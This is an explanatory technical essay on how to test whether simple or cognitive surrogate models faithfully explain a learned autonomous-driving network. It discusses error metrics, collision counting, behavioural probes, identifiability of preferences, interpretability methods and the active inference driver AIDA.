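A surrogate that is off by 0.15 m/s² in every step has a larger average error than one that is off by 4 m/s² in 1% of steps and more accurate in the rest, so it would rank lower. But if that 1% is a single second in which another car cuts in, the second surrogate's speed would be wrong by 4 m/s at the end of it. Root-mean-square error reverses the ranking (0.41 against 0.15 m/s²) because it gives large errors more weight, but it still doesn't show where they occur.

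Closed-loop trajectory error depends on whether researchers average the error over all the different drives a model produces from one start or report only the best one. Wang and colleagues built CRAFT, an add-on that makes a traffic simulator less likely to choose movements that lead to collisions or broken rules. With CRAFT, the average position error of one simulator fell from 3.9 to 3.5 m, but the error of its best drive rose from 2.0 to 3.3 m. The drives probably became more alike, so fewer happened to land close to the recording. A loss of variety would matter to an engineer whose network sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't.

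Collision rate depends heavily on whether researchers count scenes or vehicles, and on whether they include collisions that the tested vehicle didn't cause. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SMART, the traffic model on which SMART-R1 builds, had collisions in 15.1% of scenes, but only 3.1% of its vehicles collided. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, let one vehicle drive among others that followed their recorded paths, so they could run into it from behind. A version of SMART was in a collision in 4.4% of tests, against 2.7% for an agent that had learned only by driving among copies of itself. When the researchers counted only collisions that the tested vehicle caused, SMART's rate was slightly lower, at 1.6% against 2.1%, but that difference is no larger than the margin of error on the second figure.

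Two models can have the same collision rate but crash in different situations, or in the same situations after different manoeuvres. For example, the cognitive model in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) reproduced people's tendency to hit an oncoming car, but relied more on steering than people did to avoid it.

The engineer can test for specific behaviours, such as making way for a merging car, instead of averaging over everything. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) offers a template. To test for impatience, the researchers place a simulated pedestrian at the kerb and send cars past at a constant time gap that the pedestrian initially refuses. They count it as impatience if the pedestrian eventually accepts the gap. They also check whether the pedestrian, like real people, accepts more gaps when the cars are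 faster but the same number of seconds away.

An engineer who uses the impatience test should allow for chance. A model that accepts a given gap 5% of the time, however long it has waited, will have accepted one by the twentieth car in 64% of trials, so she should check that the probability of accepting rises with the wait. She should also check how much history the network receives. If it receives only one second, it can't distinguish a ten-second wait from a two-second one, and a surrogate that becomes more likely to accept a gap as the wait lengthens would be showing a behaviour the network lacks. Tests like these only cover behaviours that somebody has thought to test for.

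### Reporting by situation and severity

When an overall average is misleading, the engineer can report the average error for each type of probe, which is more informative. Before looking at any errors, she can sort her probes into types such as open road, steady following, merges with one car clearly ahead, and merges where both cars would arrive at about the same time. In the acceleration example, she would report an error of 4 m/s² for cars cutting in and 0.1 m/s² for everything else.

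Within each type, she can sort by severity. One simple measure is the constant deceleration a driver needs to avoid hitting a car ahead that holds its speed:

required deceleration = Δv² / (2d)

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a driver needs to brake at about 0.3 m/s² with 40 m left, but at 1.25 m/s² with 10 m left. The engineer should calculate this required braking at the same moment in every probe, for example when the merging car enters the lane. If she sorted the probes by the size of the surrogate's error instead, the most severe group would have the largest errors simply because of how she sorted them.

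Collision severity needs a separate measure from collision count. If the network hits a car at 1 m/s and the surrogate hits it at 10 m/s, each has one collision, but the surrogate's is more severe. Cornelisse and colleagues analyse both how severe collisions are and how often the tested vehicle causes them.

The severe groups usually have the least data. In her report on the 2025 workshop, Cornelisse wrote that researchers are getting quite good at modelling ordinary driving but struggle to extend their models of conflict to rare, high-stakes situations, probably because data are sparse and people respond differently. Small groups also give uncertain results, so even if the surrogate passes all 20 severe probes, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The engineer can at least run more probes on her network.

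### What average error left out in *Beyond RMSE*

The 2022 study by Srinivasan and colleagues is the clearest demonstration that a model's position error can be a poor guide to how closely its behaviour matches a human driver's. They used NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks from two American highways, US101 and the more congested I80. Their three models predicted human drivers directly, so none was a surrogate.

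CSP-LSTM is a neural network that arranges the tracks of nearby vehicles on a grid and predicts where one vehicle will go. IPBT proposes paths toward likely goals, uses neural networks to weight them, and revises its predictions where vehicles would collide. BIP-KM infers a driver's goal by comparing possible plans with what the driver has done so far. Its parameters have physical meanings, but it predicts each vehicle separately, without accounting for the surrounding traffic.

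| Seconds ahead | CSP-LSTM | IPBT | BIP-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 m | 1.16 m | 0.59 m |
| 3 | 2.10 m | 2.98 m | 2.81 m |
| 5 | 4.49 m | 5.62 m | 6.21 m |

These are root-mean-square position errors. CSP-LSTM had the smallest error at every horizon, and IPBT overtook BIP-KM from four seconds onward.

For each merge, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated the merging car's lead time, which is the time the highway car needs to reach the merging point minus the time the merging car needs. If the highway car is 100 m away at 25 m/s and the merging car is 60 m away at 20 m/s, the lead is 4 − 3 = 1 second. Among human drivers, a car with a clear lead goes first, and all three models matched this pattern closely. BIP-KM matched it while ignoring all other vehicles, so the pattern must follow largely from the speeds and distances. Reproducing it is therefore not evidence that a model or a surrogate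 takes account of the other driver.

The models' failure to reproduce the courtesy lane changes on US101 is harder to interpret, because the human effect may itself be due to chance. The researchers tested five look-back times on two highways, and only one of the ten tests was significant in the human data. If there were no real effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The tests overlap, so the true figure is different, but a chance result is still plausible. The US101 data they analysed also included only 111 vehicles from the on-ramp.

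The models matched human lane changes in some conditions. IPBT matched the human rate on I80 well when the cars were in conflict and the look-back was four seconds or less. For changes into a faster lane, CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM followed the human pattern fairly well on US101, but IPBT did not. On I80, CSP-LSTM and IPBT did better than BIP-KM, but all three failed at every time window except one second. Averaging the results over both highways would have hidden these reversals.

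To check safety margins, Srinivasan and colleagues added 0.3 m to every side of each vehicle and counted how often two of the enlarged outlines overlapped. Fewer than 1% of interactions were unsafe by this standard, but all three models generally did worse than human drivers. CSP-LSTM, which predicted position most accurately, performed poorly during merges on I80. BIP-KM usually did about as well as IPBT, even though only IPBT checks its predictions for collisions.

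These margins are partly due to how the test was set up. The researchers placed each predicted vehicle among others that followed their recorded paths and could not react to it. A prediction that is several metres off on a crowded road will sometimes overlap another vehicle even if the predicted manoeuvre is sensible.

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that "How low does an average error need to be?" is the wrong question. Their results support this conclusion better than they support any particular ranking of the models.

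### Tests of newer traffic agents

Researchers now rely less on position error. The Waymo realism score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, given a model's 32 drives per scene, so a model can get credit for several plausible drives. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes nine features, grouped into how vehicles move, how they interact and how they keep to the road. The result is still an average, and Pei and colleagues report that red-light violations, added in the 2025 edition, have a weight of only 5%.

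The score also rewards closeness to the recording even when the recording is wrong. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) shows a scene in which measurement noise makes a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. A safer model that avoided the edge scored significantly lower than one trained only to imitate the recordings.

Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict on a larger scale. Their CRAFT add-on cut the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8% and the share with a traffic violation from 36.5% to 26.6%, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. They attribute this to the score's preference for matching the recordings, though the loss of variety may also have contributed. Their data on SMART show how little a close match between distributions can mean. Pooled over all scenes, the distances between neighbouring vehicles had almost the same distribution in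 simulation as in the recordings, yet collisions occurred in about three times as many scenes. (The recordings themselves have "collisions" in 5.2% of scenes, probably because the estimated positions and sizes of vehicles are not exact.)

Longer drives can change how simulators rank. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* extended the test from 8 to 60 seconds. Over 8 seconds, the learned simulator TrafficBots v1.5 had scored higher than SUMO on realism (0.699 against 0.653), but over 60 seconds its collision rate was 0.25, against 0.005 for SUMO. A third simulator, SMART, had the lowest collision rate, 0.0035, but in one scene its left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and caused several collisions. A specific test for yielding on left turns would be much more likely to expose that fault than the overall collision rate.

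Another weakness of the Waymo competition is that the model controls every vehicle, including the one that stands in for the automated vehicle, so that vehicle does what the model predicts. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness in 2,636 scenes by making the automated vehicle follow a fixed path that departed from the recording, for example by stopping or turning a different way, while the model controlled only the other vehicles. With SMART, an average of 0.142 vehicles per scene were at fault in a collision with the automated vehicle, compared with 0.0125 when SMART controlled every vehicle. CAT-K, a fine-tuned version of SMART, matched the recordings better but had no fewer collisions when the automated vehicle followed the fixed path.

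The researchers chose paths that would create conflicts, so some of the elevenfold increase comes from harder scenes. They also had no recordings of people responding to the altered paths, so the test measures safety but not how humanlike the driving is. In closed-loop tests, the engineer should set the merging car's path herself and use the same path for the network and the surrogate.

ReactSim-Bench also suggests that some of her network's delay could come from how often it chooses new movements. In the main tests, the models did this only twice a second, so a simulated car could take up to half a second to respond to anything. That could account for up to half of the extra second. She should check this setting before looking for a psychological cause, and run the surrogate at the same rate as the network.

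These newer studies confirm that a model can score well on average and still react badly, but they mostly count collisions and broken rules. None of them repeats the courtesy test on a current model, so they don't show whether a network such as SMART-R1 makes way for merging cars as people do.

### Comparing people, network and surrogate

Srinivasan and colleagues applied the same behavioural tests to people and to models. Adding a surrogate to the comparison also tests it as an explanation of the network. For each human merge in her recordings, the engineer starts the network and the surrogate from the same positions, then applies one definition of each behaviour to the human, network and surrogate drives.

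| Which behave alike | What it means for the engineer |
|---|---|
| People, network and surrogate | The surrogate may explain something the network does as people do. |
| Network and surrogate, but not people | The network departs from human driving and the surrogate reproduces the departure. This is the result she needs if she wants to explain a fault. |
| People and surrogate, but not the network | The surrogate is more human-like than the network, which makes it a worse explanation of the network. |
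| People and network, but not the surrogate | The network has learned something that the surrogate lacks, so the surrogate needs revising. |

Agreement among the surrogate, the network and the human driver means little if the behaviour is easy to reproduce, as passing first turned out to be. Even on a hard test, the surrogate may match the network for the wrong reason.

A surrogate that resembles people more than the network does is easy to mistake for a success. Suppose that people start braking 1.0 s after a merging car begins to move over, the network starts after 2.0 s and the surrogate after 1.3 s. The surrogate is then the best model of people apart from the people themselves, and a paper that compared it only with human data could fairly call it an improvement on the network. But the engineer wants to know where the network's extra second comes from. With h, f and g now standing for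 the braking times of people, network and surrogate, she can calculate how much of it the surrogate reproduces:

share reproduced = (g − h) / (f − h) = (1.3 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.3

The share is 0 if the surrogate brakes when people do and 1 if it brakes when the network does. Here, at least 70% of the extra delay has a cause that the surrogate doesn't represent. The calculation works only when people and the network clearly differ, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero. Each type of merge also needs its own calculation, since a share of 1 in easy merges and 0 in tight ones could produce an acceptable average.

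Cognitive surrogates are particularly prone to this problem because psychologists designed their parts to describe people. An engineer can make it worse by restricting the parameters to values plausible for a human driver. For example, if she caps the detection threshold at a human level, the surrogate may not be able to respond as late as the network does. She should allow a much wider range when fitting, and treat a value that no person would have as a finding about the network.

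If people show a significant effect and the network doesn't, the difference between them may still not be significant, especially with only a hundred or so merges. It is better to estimate the size of the effect in each and test the difference directly. More simulated drives will narrow the estimates for the network and the surrogate, but not the human estimate, which is limited by the recordings. For near-crashes that no recording contains, she can compare only the network and the surrogate unless she puts people in a driving simulator.

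## Why a close match may still be a wrong explanation

Suppose the engineer's surrogate passes all of these tests. It brakes when the network brakes and reproduces the extra second in every type of merge, and its delay comes from a small preferred gap. The network's delay could still have a different cause, and the surrogate's predictions of what the network would do in a near-crash could be wrong.

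### Different beliefs and preferences, the same driving

In an example from Wei, one driver follows closely because she wants a small gap. Another wants a larger gap but expects the current one to widen on its own. Neither changes speed, so an observer can't tell which driver is which.

A constructed version shows how complete the match can be. Let d be the current gap, and suppose each driver accelerates in proportion to the gap she expects minus the gap she prefers. The first driver prefers 20 m and expects the gap to stay as it is. The second prefers 30 m and expects the gap to grow by 10 m:

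first driver: acceleration = k · (d − 20)

second driver: acceleration = k · ((d + 10) − 30) = k · (d − 20)

Better-chosen speeds could separate the two IDM drivers described earlier, but not these two, because their formulas are identical at every gap and speed.

Wei ran into this problem when fitting an active inference model directly to human drivers. Infinitely many combinations of belief and preference may make the recorded actions equally likely. Some of them describe a driver with badly mistaken beliefs about traffic, and a simulated driver with those beliefs may crash or fail to act because it doesn't recognise its situation.

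To reduce this ambiguity, Wei rewarded the model for beliefs that correctly predict what the driver observes next. If gaps in the recordings rarely open by 10 m, the second driver's expectation scores badly and the fit favours the first driver. The recordings don't determine how much weight this reward should get, so Wei tried three weights and chose the one that best balanced accurate beliefs against accurate predictions of behaviour. Wei still could not rule out either of two explanations for the drive that the fitted model predicted worst: drivers with similar beliefs had acted differently, or similar observations had led them to very different beliefs.

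Favouring accurate beliefs is reasonable when modelling experienced drivers, whose expectations about traffic are probably mostly right. It is riskier for the engineer, because one of her candidate explanations is that the network behaves as if the merging car will yield when it won't. Wei's reward would count against that explanation before she had run any probes.

She might hope that the simplest combination is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour π perfectly looks for pairs that satisfy:

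p(R) = π

Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because the planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity narrows the choice, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. One describes a driver who values braking exactly when she brakes and always does what she values most. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a plausible pair also leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the description hardly longer. For example, a driver who wants to avoid collisions and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants collisions but plans as if she wanted to avoid them.

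The absurd pairs are short because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic pair also has to specify each of the driver's biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes realistic pairs longer, and they support the claim with an informal argument. Their proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest.

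They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which can't come from observation alone. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The result applies when the planner could be anything. A cognitive surrogate allows only a narrow family of planners, which excludes the driver who plans backward. In effect, the engineer made her normative assumption when she chose the cognitive model. If the fit then gives a single preferred gap, her choice is part of the reason. With human drivers, she would have other grounds for the assumption, since people can say what they want and psychologists have studied how they decide. She has much weaker grounds for assuming that a network trained to choose template motions has preferences and makes plans to satisfy them.

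The engineer can still narrow the possibilities with probes that change what a driver should expect. Suppose the car ahead is stuck behind a lorry, so the gap can't widen. At 20 m, the first driver in the constructed example holds her speed as before. The second no longer expects the extra 10 m, so she brakes. If the network brakes too, the engineer should check whether it simply keeps farther back whenever a lorry is nearby, perhaps by replacing the lorry with a car. But the probe can't distinguish the first driver from one who always expects an extra 10 m, whatever the scene, because the two behave the same way everywhere.

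Gaze recordings could show whether a human driver looked at the merging car before it entered her lane, but not what she expected it to do. For a network, the engineer can hide the merging car from its input for the first second. If the braking doesn't change, it didn't depend on the car during that second. The engineer still wouldn't know whether the network had failed to detect the car or had detected it and given it no weight.

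### Agreement that ends where the tests end

A surrogate can match the network in every probe the engineer runs and still fail in the next one. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found such failures in small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

In one study, researchers trained networks on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, and tested whether each network could choose the right closing bracket. They then simplified the part of the network that determines which earlier brackets it uses. They altered the network's internals instead of fitting a surrogate, but both methods raise the question of whether a simplified version that agrees with the original on familiar cases also agrees on new ones.

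One simplified version of a neural network reduced its internal representations to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, it made nearly the same predictions as the original network. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would therefore have underestimated the original.

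Another simplification made the network use only one earlier bracket at a time. This version stayed faithful to the original on new patterns. But when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so a researcher relying on the simplified version would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues also trained networks to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java did not worsen the match. The gap between languages was largest when the network had to use one feature precisely, such as to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying a single component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in an unseen language. If driving networks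 are similar, a surrogate is more likely to fail when another car cuts in than in steady following, where the last few speeds nearly determine the next one.

For the engineer, overestimating the network is the more dangerous mistake. The IDM driver from earlier brakes at about 2.5 m/s² when closing at 5 m/s on a car 40 m ahead. Suppose the network does the same, but never brakes harder than that because its training data contained little hard braking. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the IDM driver brakes at the car's limit of 8 m/s² and matches the lead car's speed after the gap has shrunk by about 6 m. The network would need 20 m, so it hits the car ahead at a closing speed of 5 m/s. The surrogate avoids the crash because the IDM's formula produces harder braking as danger increases, but ordinary merges would not have tested whether the network also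 brakes harder.

Including near-crashes when fitting the surrogate may not be enough to make its explanation correct. Friedman and colleagues expect a wider range of data to help in some cases, but they warn that a simplified model may still miss features that the original represents only weakly and needs only in unusual cases. They compare this with early research on the eye, which used simple bars and grids and so could not have revealed that some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background. An engineer whose probes all contain a single merging car could miss something similar.

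She would also gain little by adding a few near-crashes to a large set of ordinary merges. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single model fitted to mixed data follows the largest group. If 990 ordinary probes each indicate a headway of 1.5 s and ten near-crashes each indicate 0.5 s, the average is 1.49 s, which describes only ordinary driving.

Pooling the data can even reverse a relationship. Suppose the network brakes harder at short gaps in both slow and fast traffic, but short gaps occur mainly in slow traffic, where all braking is gentle. In the pooled data, short gaps would be associated with gentler braking. Fitting the near-crashes separately avoids both problems, but the result covers only the kinds of near-crash the engineer thought to include.

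### A threshold in the surrogate but not in the network

Suppose the surrogate is the Delft merging model, in which a driver changes plan when perceived risk rises above a threshold. Even if it matches the network closely, the network may not calculate risk or compare it with anything. For example, one program might compute a risk and brake whenever it exceeds 0.3, while another looks up its braking in a huge table of the first program's outputs. The two would drive identically, although the second neither computes a risk nor applies a threshold.

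If the engineer only wants to predict the network's behavior within the range she has tested, "it brakes when risk exceeds 0.3" is a good summary. The difference matters when she wants to change the network. Lowering the threshold in the first program makes it brake earlier in every merge, whereas in the table she could correct the entries for one kind of merge without changing the others. Retraining the network on a few corrected merges might have either effect, and she can't tell which from the surrogate.

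To find out more, she would have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for several driving networks, including the traffic model SMART, in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a network's activations, which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Researchers call this linear probing, which is unrelated to probe scenarios. To check that the classifier wasn't just learning to make the prediction on its own, they trained another on the network's raw input and compared the two. The classifier trained on SMART's activations kept its advantage even at four seconds, whereas for a network trained by behaviour cloning the advantage tended to shrink.

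In near-collisions, the networks often failed to predict the other vehicle's movements in time. Jeon and colleagues also altered a network's activations to correct a mistaken prediction, and the plan they decoded for its own car became safer. This is evidence that the network uses its predictions when it plans, but they measured the improvement only in the decoded plan, which is weaker evidence than safer driving would be.

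The engineer could use the same method on her late-braking network. If the merging car's future position becomes decodable only a second late, the network is probably predicting it late. If the position is decodable in time and the network still brakes late, the cause is more likely to be how the network uses the prediction. For example, it may tolerate small gaps. She would also need to alter the activations, because a classifier can decode information that the network never uses.

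Jeon and colleagues also removed surrounding vehicles at random. The networks drove worse even when the removal should have made driving easier, which suggests that they partly relied on vehicles irrelevant to their task. A cognitive surrogate would usually have no parameter to represent this reliance.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that plans an automated vehicle's path from a single front camera. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features formed four groups, for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. These groups identified the intended route with 98.3% accuracy.

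That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the network receives the intended route as an input. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the camera image explained 14.3% of the variation in the features alone and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds therefore came from the intended route and the car's recent motion.

Altering the features gives better evidence. When Gagvani and colleagues strengthened individual features, the planned braking, curvature and sideways movement changed steadily in a predictable direction. Still, a feature that increases braking may only mean "slow down", which doesn't explain why the network slows down in one merge and not in another. Gagvani and colleagues also tested the network only in open loop.

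Other studies suggest further ways to alter activations. *Words in Motion* (2024) computes the difference between a motion-forecasting network's activations for opposite kinds of example and uses that difference to control the network. The engineer could try this with merges in which the other car yields and merges in which it doesn't. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) replaces the value of one feature at a time with its dataset average and measures how much each of the network's outputs changes.

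To test the risk threshold convincingly, the engineer would look for a pattern in the network's activations that rises and falls with the surrogate's calculated risk, and check whether it reaches about the same level just before the network brakes in different merges. She would then artificially raise or lower the pattern's level to see whether the network brakes earlier or later, as the surrogate predicts. Neither Jeon and colleagues nor Gagvani and colleagues fitted a cognitive model, so their results show that parts of this test are feasible but not how it would turn out.

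Even a successful test would need repeating under other conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns, based mainly on evidence from language models, that the effects of such changes depend heavily on their location in the network and their strength. A change can also unintentionally activate a correlated feature, or remove a symptom without altering the underlying computation.

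### When there is no short, faithful description

So far, the engineer has had a surrogate that matches the network, at least in her tests. But she may not find one that is also short enough to understand.

A rule for when to brake may have no short description. Twenty yes-or-no facts can describe about a million different scenes, and a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each scene, so there are roughly 2^1,000,000 possible rules. There are fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of 1,000 bits or less, so almost none of the rules has a description that short. A trained network is far from a random choice among these rules, because it learned from people who drive in fairly regular ways. It may still have a short description, but the engineer can't take that for granted.

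Even if a suitable surrogate exists, finding it may take too much computation. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) show this in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* with rules that count reasons. A driving version might list possible warnings, such as the merging car's indicator, and predict braking if enough of the important ones are present. Each warning has a weight of 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't, so anyone can see which warnings the rule depends on.

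Finding a rule that predicts well can be easy even when finding the right explanation is hard. A computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 warnings, but it can't try every combination of 200. Finding the right combination is an NP-hard problem, which no known method can always solve quickly. If the weights can be any numbers, standard methods quickly find a rule that predicts well, but that rule might give one warning a weight of 0.37 and another −1.2, which is harder to interpret.

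Reichman and colleagues add that it is hard to verify that a network has a property we would expect of a sensible explanation. In the IDM, for instance, a shorter gap at the same speeds always means harder braking or weaker acceleration. The engineer can test her network for this property with as many probes as she likes, but proving that it holds in every situation could be very difficult.

These results concern the worst cases. Reichman and colleagues note that some explanatory models are easy to fit, including two standard accounts of how people discount future rewards. Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems can be tractable in practice. Solvers for one important class of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware.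 The engineer probably has enough computing power to fit the IDM's five parameters, but she may not have enough to find the best combination of several hundred possible terms.

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation which always agreed with a black box could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and people relying on it may not know when. Rudin therefore recommends using an interpretable model from the start when the stakes are high.

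Rudin's objection is strong against choosing a black box and planning to explain it later, but weaker against the engineer, who has to explain a network that already exists. If her surrogate matched the network throughout some range of driving, she would learn that the network is unnecessary there. If it matched only in some types of merge, she could measure where the surrogate fails and avoid using it there. The objection is still as strong for situations she hasn't tested.

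### Surrogates as toy models

The philosopher Andrés Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that very simple, openly inaccurate surrogates can help people understand a black box they use, much as a false model helps people understand gases. In that model, which physicists use to explain how gases behave, molecules are infinitely small and never collide.

Páez doesn't claim that surrogates work exactly like toy models. A physicist can improve a toy model by adding back the missing details, but doing this to a surrogate until it was exact would reproduce the black box. Several surrogates can also be equally accurate while relying on different features. Páez therefore values a surrogate for what it helps its users do, such as anticipate how a change to the input would alter the outcome.

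The examples Páez uses support this to different degrees. In one, a checklist that used only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court performed as well as complex models with 64 features in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. But the researchers fitted the checklist to data from court cases, not to a black box's outputs. The example shows that a simple model can sometimes replace a complex one, which is closer to Rudin's position.

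A decision tree for diabetes risk is a better example because its developers extracted it from a black box. The tree predicted less accurately than the black box, but people using the tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people using a list of rules. Researchers often don't test explanations on users. In a survey cited by Páez, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one common type of explanation had done so.

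For a safety decision, the engineer needs more than a surrogate that people find helpful. Suppose two surrogates have equal fidelity, but one attributes the late braking to late detection and the other to a small preferred gap. Either could help a colleague understand that the network brakes late in tight merges. But the first would lead the engineer to train the network more on cars that are still on the ramp, and the second would lead her to add a penalty for small gaps.

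The engineer can choose between surrogates using Páez's own standard, that understanding the network means being able to change it successfully. She can write down what each surrogate predicts a repair will do, retrain a copy of the network and compare the result with the predictions. A surrogate that predicts the outcome correctly deserves more confidence for repairs of that kind, even if it leaves out most of what the network computes.

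Physicists can rely on the ideal gas model partly because measurements have shown where it becomes inaccurate, such as at high pressure. The engineer doesn't know whether her surrogate still matches the network in near-crashes she hasn't tested. If someone asks whether the network would avoid a particular collision, she should run the network in that situation. The surrogate can help her decide which situations to try first.

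## Building cognitive structure into the learned model instead

A surrogate can misdescribe a network because the two are separate models. If the driver model itself contains the psychological components, the engineer can interpret it directly, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. This doesn't explain the network she already has, but she could replace that network if the new model predicted human driving about as well. Researchers have built several such models, but each still has a part that is hard to interpret.

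### An active inference driver that learns from recordings

Wei's Active Inference Driving Agent (AIDA) is an active inference model that learns its beliefs and preferences from recordings instead of having them tuned by hand. It observes the gap to the car ahead, the speed difference, and how fast the car's image is growing relative to its size, which is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap. From these observations it assigns a probability to each of 20 categories of situation, and these probabilities make up its belief. It then scores 15 typical accelerations, looking up to three seconds ahead, and gives the highest probability to those most likely to lead to situations it prefers.

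Training determines what each category looks like, how each acceleration moves the driver from one category to another, which categories the driver prefers, and how far ahead she plans. It adjusts all of these together until the model gives high probability to the accelerations that people chose. It also includes the reward for accurate beliefs described earlier.

The data came from drone recordings of a 175-metre stretch of highway in China. Wei selected 1,254 car-following trajectories averaging 14 seconds each, about five hours of driving in total. Wei used 70% of them to train the model and the rest to test it on new drivers in the same lanes. Another 100 trajectories came from the lanes in the opposite direction, where traffic was faster and less dense.

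Wei compared AIDA with the IDM and two behaviour-cloning networks. One network used only the current observation, while the other was recurrent, meaning it also kept a summary of earlier observations. Wei withheld the driver's own speed from AIDA and both networks because earlier studies had found that models given such information may simply repeat the driver's last action. Wei trained each model 15 times, using a different random seed each time.

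| Test | Familiar lanes | New lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: error in the next acceleration | AIDA was best, followed by the recurrent network, the simple network and the IDM. | AIDA and both networks did about equally well, and all three beat the IDM. |
| Closed loop: distance from the human driver's position | The simple network was best, followed by AIDA, the IDM and the recurrent network. | The simple network was best and AIDA came second. |
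| Closed loop: collisions with the car ahead | The IDM had none. AIDA and the recurrent network varied widely between seeds. | No model had any. |

The psychological structure reduced accuracy only slightly on these tests. The simple network's advantage in closed loop was statistically significant, but every model's typical position error in the familiar lanes was between 1.8 and 2.8 metres, less than the length of a car.

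The collisions are more worrying. AIDA's best training runs collided in at most 1% of familiar-lane drives, but other runs collided much more often. The IDM never collided, so the paper's conclusion that AIDA outperformed it "on all metrics" is wrong. Wei also calculated the position and acceleration errors from the middle half of the test drives, leaving out the best and worst quarters. This stops a few strange drives from dominating the result, but a model could do very badly in a quarter of its drives without affecting its score.

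The comparison also doesn't include the kind of network the engineer has. The two behaviour-cloning networks had 4,125 and 6,465 parameters and AIDA had 7,670, compared with about seven million in SMART-R1. The study shows that the structure reduces accuracy only a little in small car-following models, but it doesn't show how much accuracy she would lose by giving up a current traffic model. AIDA observes only the car ahead, so it couldn't respond to a car on an on-ramp until that car was in front of it.

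### Reading the preferences and repairing a crash

To see what AIDA had learned, Wei drew 200 observations from each of the 20 categories and plotted how strongly the model preferred them. The preference was strongest for a gap of 18 metres with both cars travelling at the same speed. The human drivers in the recordings accelerated and braked very little in such situations, which suggests that they were content with them too.

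The plots also showed that AIDA distinguished speed differences more finely at short gaps than at long ones, and that it braked less for the same closing speed when the gap was long. Both behaviors are sensible. An engineer could use plots like these to predict roughly what the model will do without running it.

The 18 metres partly reflects how fast traffic was moving in the training lanes, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant of human psychology. AIDA doesn't observe its own speed, so it can't prefer a longer gap when it is travelling faster, even though 18 metres is a headway of 1.8 seconds at 10 m/s and only 0.9 seconds at 20 m/s. Wei also doesn't report whether all 15 training runs learned the same preference, which would be worth checking because their collision rates differed so much.

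The separate parts were most useful in diagnosing a rear-end collision. In one closed-loop test in a familiar lane, AIDA braked correctly at first, and its belief followed the closing gap. About three seconds before the collision, the belief stopped responding, although the image of the car ahead was growing faster and faster relative to its size. The model also became less certain about how hard to brake and did not stop in time. Wei concluded that the categories were at fault. The recordings contained no crashes, so AIDA had not learned to recognise a near-crash.

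If that diagnosis was right, better beliefs should prevent the crash without any change to the preferences. Wei kept AIDA's learned preferences but replaced its learned expectations with simple physics, in which the car ahead keeps its current speed. A standard planning algorithm then searched for the accelerations that best satisfied those preferences. The modified model avoided every collision in the same test drives. But many more of its drives were far from the human ones, probably because real drivers ahead don't keep a constant speed.

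The result supports the diagnosis, but the repair changed more than the beliefs. The new planner planned only 0.6 seconds ahead, whereas AIDA could plan up to three seconds ahead, and it used exact gaps and speeds instead of 20 categories. Any of these changes might have helped prevent the crashes. A cleaner test would keep AIDA's planner and add only categories for near-crashes.

Still, the engineer can't make this kind of repair to a behaviour-cloning network, because it has no separate set of expectations to replace. She would have to retrain it or alter its activations, which might change the preferences it encodes along with the expectations.

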